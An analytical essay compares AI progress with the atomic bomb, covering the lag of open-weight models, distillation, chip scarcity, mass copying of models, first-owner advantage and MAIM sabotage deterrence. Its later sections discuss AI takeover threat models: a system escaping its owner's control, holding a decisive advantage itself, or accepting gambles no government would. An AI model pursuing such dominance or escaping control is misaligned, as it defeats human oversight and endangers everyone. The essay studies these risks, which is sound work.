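Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests and puts the lag since January 2026 at four months on average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for 3 December of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimates about eight months for DeepSeek V4, which is also Chinese.

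The choice of test explains some of this disagreement. An online analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to general ability.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in computer security in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. AISI warns that this result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large gains that two closed models made in April 2026. The caution seems justified. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in this field at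 six to seven months. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American test found Kimi K3 better at offensive tasks than an earlier open-weight model but far worse than the leading American models.

All these figures are measured from the release of a closed model. Companies also hold back stronger models, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer. If a company kept a model private for six months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months later, the real lag would be ten months. The Soviet Union, with Fuchs's help, tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the Trinity test.

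### Learning from a rival's model

AI developers behind the leader can stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less computing power because the stronger model has already produced good answers to learn from. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart, because a country cannot make plutonium by studying how another country's bomb explodes.

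Epoch AI calculates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, takes only around 4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Distilled models scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion weights, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. Distillation therefore transfers much of a model's ability, but a small model can't hold all of it.

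Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and by one estimate MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

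The available evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed across a broad range of abilities by several times, but probably not by the roughly ten times that the poorer companies would need. Reasoning models also seem to need much training by trial and error, which a developer can't skip by copying answers. Epoch AI admits that the data behind its estimate are patchy, and the savings on a single narrow skill can be much larger.

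Distillation mainly helps a company catch up, and it works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model. If the leader reserved that model for its own staff, followers would lose the answers they train on and would have to rely on what they could learn about the leader's methods, or on theft.

### Are chips AI's uranium?

Supporters of the nuclear comparison reply that AI does have a scarce material, the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models. Sastry and colleagues liken chips to uranium in nuclear energy, as an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips and uranium both have civilian and military uses, require large investments and come in quantities that inspectors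 can count.

Some supporters conclude that governments should know where every high-end chip is and keep it away from terrorists, much as they try to with fissile material. Malo Bourgon leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon suggests that inspectors could begin with simple methods borrowed from nuclear agreements, and that chips could later contain mechanisms to prove what their owners use them for. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which found that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than checking some nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods early enough.

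Chips are scarce now. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that chip production limits how fast companies can expand their computing power, and that new factories take years to build. But the shortage is of manufacturing capacity, not of a rare material. TSMC and its suppliers can eventually make more chips, and high prices give them a strong incentive to do so.

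Nuclear specialists have objected to the comparison on other grounds. Panda heads one passage "fissile material is not compute" and points out that physicists can calculate in advance roughly how much uranium or plutonium a weapon needs. Nobody can calculate how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs, because the system's ability also depends on its data, design and training. PRCP concludes that a significant quantity of computing power "will always be a moving target".

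The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which scored 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than a third as many. That 22-point gap is nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the reduction may come from distillation, which would mean that Moonshot relied on computing power others had already used. The source of the reduction hardly matters to anyone trying to stop a particular ability from spreading.

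Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of three every year. Someone who secretly holds one percent of the chips needed today will have enough in a little over four years:

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Someone who hid one percent of a critical mass in 1945 would still have far too little material for a bomb today. Better designs have reduced the amount a weapon needs, but far more slowly than threefold a year.

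More efficient methods help the leading companies too, so a shortage of chips can still determine who trains the best model, even though it can't keep the abilities of earlier models rare. The comparison with uranium is therefore much stronger for the competition to build the most capable model than for the spread of an existing ability. Most nuclear policy concerns that kind of spread, since even an old, crude atomic bomb can destroy a city.

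Chips are also harder to police than fissile material. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they detect plutonium. Highly enriched uranium has few uses outside weapons, naval reactors and research, while the same AI chips can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. Klyman and Piliero observe that a reactor can run without the two processes that yield bomb material, but there is no comparable way to separate a peaceful model from a harmful one. States have always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private companies design, make and own most AI chips.

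AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and argues that governments can't reliably keep any of the inputs to AI from others. It cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up. This conclusion seems too strong. Smuggling shows that chips get past export controls, but Chinese developers still have far less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI thinks this gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, partly because of the controls. Even a restriction that lasts only a few years could matter a great deal if takeoff happens in that time.

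Sastry and colleagues note another flaw in their own comparison. Chips process data, so they correspond more closely to the plants at Oak Ridge than to the uranium those plants processed. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a company can use the same chips to train one model, run it for a while, and then train the next.

### What scarcity does to the first success

The shortage of fissile material delayed the first bomb, but it also helped make the bomb's arrival abrupt. While the plants slowly produced uranium and plutonium, the designers at Los Alamos worked on the rest of the weapon, so they could build a complete bomb almost immediately once they had enough material. The shortage made the arrival abrupt only because half a critical mass was useless as a weapon.

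AI developers who are short of chips can train a smaller model or train for less time. A chip shortage should therefore slow gains in ability without concentrating them into a jump, unless ability itself has a threshold.

Scarcity could cause a jump if it ended suddenly. If governments capped the size of training runs for five years while researchers found methods that tripled efficiency every year, a company could get 3⁵ = 243 times as much out of the same chips by the end. Lifting the cap would release most of that gain in a single training run. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale, and a strict cap would prevent many of them. Still, a government that wanted to avoid a jump would do better to raise the cap gradually.

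### One model, millions of copies

AI differs most from the bomb after the first success. The United States had to produce more fissile material for every additional weapon, but an AI company can copy a new model onto all its chips as soon as training ends.

A short calculation shows how many copies the training chips alone could run. Processing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If C is the number of operations in training, N the number of weights used for each token, v the number of tokens that each copy processes per second, and T the length of training in seconds, then

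copies = C ÷ (2 × N × v × T)

For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI gives C as 4 × 10²⁴ and N as 37 billion. Take training as 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds, and let each copy write 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 20 × 5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 520,000 copies

Chips are less efficient at running a model than at training it, so this estimate is too high. In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that about 1,800 chips were producing 168 billion tokens a day, at a little over 20 tokens a second for each user. That is about 90,000 conversations at once, or 50 per chip. At that rate, the 2,048 chips of the same type that DeepSeek used to train R1's underlying model could run about 100,000 copies, a fifth of the theoretical figure.

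Leading companies now have far more hardware, and Epoch AI expects them to have single data centres with millions of chips soon. At 50 copies per chip, a million chips like DeepSeek's could run 50 million copies of R1. A more advanced model might need ten times as much computing power per copy, so the same chips could run 5 million copies, all available within days of the end of training. A copy isn't equivalent to a human worker, since it may be much faster at some tasks and useless at others. Still, no nuclear power has ever been able to multiply its first weapon at anything like this rate.

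But those chips would already have been running the previous model, so the effect of the switch depends on how much better the new one is. If it is slightly better, few people will notice when five million copies of it replace five million copies of the old one. If it can do AI research without human help and its predecessor couldn't, millions of new researchers start work in the same week. Easy copying would spread the effects of such a jump almost at once, but it doesn't make the jump any more likely.

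Once all of a company's chips are running the new model, the company can add copies only by buying more hardware or running each copy on less hardware. Moonshot reached this limit three days after announcing Kimi K3. The bomb appeared suddenly, but a shortage of fissile material slowed its build-up, and the American stockpile took several years to grow from a few weapons to more than a hundred. AI could easily follow the reverse pattern, in which progress up to a new model is gradual but the model is used on a vast scale immediately.

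### How quickly others could follow

Imitation affects how suddenly everyone other than the leader has to deal with a new ability, though it doesn't speed up the leader. AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed systems have a few months to fix their software before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards and run it on private machines that nobody monitors.

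Attackers can already do a lot with open models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Anyone with that much money and a copy of the model could presumably have done the same.

The lag could also fall to zero overnight. If a government or a criminal group stole the weights of the best closed model, it would go from months behind the leader to level with it, as far as its chips allowed. This would be a discontinuity for the thief even if the leader had advanced smoothly. The Soviet Union still had to build the bomb that Fuchs described, whereas stolen weights are a finished model.

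Other countries might not learn of a model's theft for some time. Aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute recounts that some senior American officials still refused to believe their monopoly had ended. A stolen model leaves no such traces when run in an ordinary data centre. Other governments might find out only from what the thief did with it, which would shorten their warning further and make it harder for the leading country to judge how much of its lead remained.

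## What the first owner gains

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some people who expect a sudden takeoff think the first owner of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field, will hold a similar monopoly and be able to do much more with it. Their argument assumes a jump both in what the technology can do and in what its owner can do. The bomb was clearly a jump in what weapons could do, but it is much less clear that it brought a jump in what the United States could do.

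### The argument from a lead

Nick Bostrom gives a careful version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for complete world domination, and argues roughly as follows:

1. Rival projects to build an important technology usually finish between a few months and a few years apart.
2. If takeoff takes less time than that, the leading project will complete its takeoff before the next one starts.
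3. The leader can then stop the others from catching up.

For the first step, he compares six Cold War technologies. The gap between the superpowers ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was 49 months.

A takeoff that lasts a year might still produce a single winner. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead that needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, having started in month 6, won't reach even the nine-month point until month 15. A simple formula shows why the same lead can mean so much more late in a takeoff. If both projects follow the same path and their AIs' ability doubles at a steady rate, then

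leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable as the follower's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on the bomb. He brings in the American nuclear monopoly later, as a "vaguely analogous" case, and says only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. He raises the case mainly to ask whether a country with such an advantage would use it.

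Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the owners of superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over everyone else, a situation he thinks the world hasn't seen since the start of the atomic era. His main military example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. If self-improvement is fast, he thinks a few months might be enough.

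Aschenbrenner's claim about years roughly follows from his assumptions, but his claim about months doesn't. At ten years of progress per year, a six-month lead is worth only five years of military technology. To argue that months would be decisive, he relies on further possibilities, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces. The Gulf War coalition had already built its better weapons, and it still spent months moving them into place and more than five weeks bombing before the ground war began. A country with a six-month lead in AI might have designs for better weapons but few of the weapons themselves.

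### The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that people overrate the atomic bomb and underrate the hydrogen bomb, which followed seven years later. He calls the atomic bomb "a more efficient bombing campaign" because it did to Hiroshima what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo. The hydrogen bomb was a thousand times more powerful and could annihilate a country. He expects human-level AI to resemble the atomic bomb and superintelligence, perhaps less than a year later, to resemble the hydrogen bomb.

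His figures are roughly right. The first full hydrogen device, which the United States tested in November 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and one tested in 1954 was a thousand times as powerful. The 1952 device alone released more energy than the whole American stockpile of 1950 could have, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes, too much for any aircraft to carry. The radius of blast damage also increases only with the cube root of the energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy extends the damage ten times as far, over an area only about a hundred times as large.

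The comparison supports Aschenbrenner's point that the second step can matter more than the first. It gives less support to his claims about what the first owner gains. Bostrom estimates that the Soviet Union was only about 36 months behind with the hydrogen bomb, a shorter lag than with the atomic bomb. The United States didn't dictate terms to anyone during those months either.

### What the monopoly was worth

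The American monopoly was weak at first because the United States had few bombs. The table gives the official count from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993), a higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, and the official figure for the stockpile's total explosive energy.

| Year | Bombs (official) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total energy, in thousands of tons of TNT |
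|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9,530 |

On either count, the arsenal was for most of the monopoly far smaller than the military thought it needed. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) gives an estimated requirement of 400 bombs and quotes a witness who recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947.

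The Air Force would also have struggled to deliver the bombs it had. In *Atomic Cowboys*, Battle (2026) calls the monopoly largely a paper tiger. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had 22 aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some Soviet targets, and their maps and photographs were often out of date. A war plan from that year, Broiler, assigned 34 bombs to 24 Soviet cities when the official stockpile was 13. The planners had assumed that at least 100 would be available. They couldn't easily have known the real number, because the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the details of the stockpile from most of the officers planning to use it.

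By 1949 the United States had more bombs, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of six officers what an attack on 70 Soviet target areas would achieve. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed, as instructed, that every bomb in the plan reached its target. The officers concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity and might kill 2.7 million people, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would strengthen most Soviet citizens' will to fight. It also would not seriously reduce the Red Army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would slow the army later. The officers still valued the bomb highly as the only way to do serious damage fast, and they wanted the United States to be ready to use it early. But they saw it as one part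 of a long war that other forces would have to win. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three and a half months after the report.

Soviet behaviour fits this assessment. In September 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Their conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its monopoly, a United Nations agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly may have deterred him from doing more, but he didn't act as if he had to accept whatever terms Washington set.

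### The war nobody started

A monopoly is also worth little to an owner who won't use it. Bostrom notes that some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, wanted the United States to launch or threaten a first strike before anyone else had the bomb. The government never adopted the idea. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, officials rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a major statement of Cold War policy, and Truman rejected it in a national broadcast.

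Readers of Martin's dialogue about explosives disagreed about whether such a war could have worked. One thought that a few dozen atomic bombs would have let the United States and its allies defeat the Soviet Union, and that a more warlike country might have gone on to take over the world. Another replied that the bombs could probably have crippled a Soviet advance into Western Europe, but that too few bombers would have got through to devastate the Soviet homeland. This reader thought that nuclear weapons became decisive only with hundreds of intercontinental missiles carrying hydrogen bombs, and that the United States of 1965 could have dictated any terms it liked to the world of the late 1940s.

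The dispute was partly about words, because the first reader meant an advantage that would win a hard war and the second meant one that would make resistance pointless. The Harmon committee's findings support the second reader, as does the fact that the Soviet Union kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's estimate of deaths from the atomic attack. But no country ever had the advantage that America's 1965 arsenal would have given it over a country without nuclear weapons. America would have needed a lead of nearly twenty years, but its lead was four years, and by 1965 the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads too.

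So the bomb's sudden gain in power only partly carried over to its owner. Fat Man set its record for energy per kilogram on the day it exploded, but the United States needed more than a decade of building bombs, aircraft and missiles, and finding targets for them, before it could destroy the Soviet Union. That was long enough for the Soviet Union to do the same. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, finds this pattern throughout the Cold War. The Soviet Union eventually matched each American technical lead, and the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it.

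### A lead that can lengthen itself

Unlike an atomic bomb, a strong AI can help its owner build a stronger one, so its first owner could gain more than the nuclear precedent suggests. AI developers' leads usually last only months, and by that precedent such a short lead would bring rather little. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could expand rapidly once one group has automated AI research. With a big enough lead, that group could interfere with its rivals' AI projects and then build an economic and eventually a military advantage.

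Some obstacles of the 1940s would also matter less. A company can copy a finished model onto all its chips within days, and an attack on computer networks doesn't depend on the range of a bomber. An AI that could find an enemy's weak points would make up for the kind of poor intelligence that hampered American planners.

In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Grace objected to the idea that the lead will grow. Until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, it improves mostly through people's work and progress elsewhere in the world. Rivals can use much of that progress too, so they should improve at a similar pace. The leader breaks away only once its AI does most of the work, so the argument for a decisive advantage depends on disputed estimates of how quickly the AI would then improve itself.

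The first owner's gain also depends on its size. In the same discussion, Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If AI made the team a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets by force than the company was to start seizing theirs. AI companies have since become much larger. One that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to match that team after a ten-thousandfold gain, but its data centres would still be on some government's territory.

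Nine countries already have nuclear weapons. To dictate terms to one of them, the owner of a superintelligence would have to be able to disarm it or block its missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks this likely, and suggests that better sensors could find submarines while swarms of tiny drones sabotaged missiles on the ground. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* takes such weapons seriously but calls undermining mutual assured destruction "a high bar". Contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or would mainly spread destructive abilities more widely, in which case the first owner's gain would be brief.

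### A weapon and an agent

The largest difference between the two cases is that an AI might not do what its owner decides. Bostrom traces who controlled the bomb. Scientists and engineers built it, the army directed them, the government directed the army, and the government answered to American voters, who were about a tenth of the world's adults. People could argue about who in that chain should decide, but the bomb could not act against the decision, because it did nothing until a crew dropped it.

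An AI system that makes and carries out plans may not do what its owner intends. If it is also far more capable than its owner, the system itself could hold the decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to build such a system first, accepts that there is "a real possibility that we will lose control" as people hand more decisions to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have already held back models because they struggled to make them safe, which shows that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control.

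US restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945-49, when the country didn't try to conquer anyone, is only limited reassurance about AI. Bostrom asks which of the reasons for that restraint would apply to an AI. States seldom stake everything on a gamble, because a tenfold gain in territory isn't worth a large risk of losing it all, but an AI might accept gambles that no government would. Conspirators also worry that some of their number will later turn on the rest, a problem that a single AI system wouldn't have. And while a nuclear war of conquest would have done appalling harm, an AI with enough technical superiority might win with little. One reader in Grace's discussion suggested that the United States would probably have declined an even chance of world domination or destruction, but that an AI with vast ambitions might not. Nuclear history offers no evidence on whether real AI systems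 will have such goals.

Because a developer could lose control of its AI systems, a lead is also useful as time for safety checks. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it could, for example, pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. A developer with a four-month lead would end up two months behind if it paused that long and its rivals didn't. The pressure to skip the checks is therefore strongest when the race is close. The bomb's history has no parallel to this, because the United States didn't have to choose between keeping its lead and keeping control of its bombs.

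### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals may act before any country wins the race to superintelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI executive Alexandr Wang that countries will deter one another from bidding for dominance because each will expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A country that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have reason to sabotage the project, at first by secretly spoiling training runs and in the extreme by attacking data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the idea as a repeat of nuclear history, in which the pursuit of monopoly gave way to the stability of mutual assured destruction.

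Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests, because it relies on threatening to attack before a rival has the dangerous technology, instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. That is closer to what Russell and von Neumann wanted in the 1940s and Truman never did. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq couldn't strike back with nuclear weapons. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would risk a war between nuclear powers, so either government might doubt that the other would go through with it.

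Timing is a harder problem. If a small lead can grow as fast as IAPS describes, a rival has to act early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous. Nobody knows what level of ability would mark the point of no return. Sabotage may also delay the project only briefly, since a developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere. Unlike MAIM's supporters, Aschenbrenner thinks any arms-control balance around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because racing ahead would be too easy and too tempting. He thinks only a healthy lead for the democracies would leave room for safety.

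Neither side has shown that its strategy would work, and both assume that governments can tell roughly how far ahead a rival is. That makes even modest contacts between the United States and China useful. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help a government distinguish an accident in a data centre from an attack on it. But it wouldn't reveal how capable an unreleased model was, and the two countries have announced no limit on how far either may develop AI.
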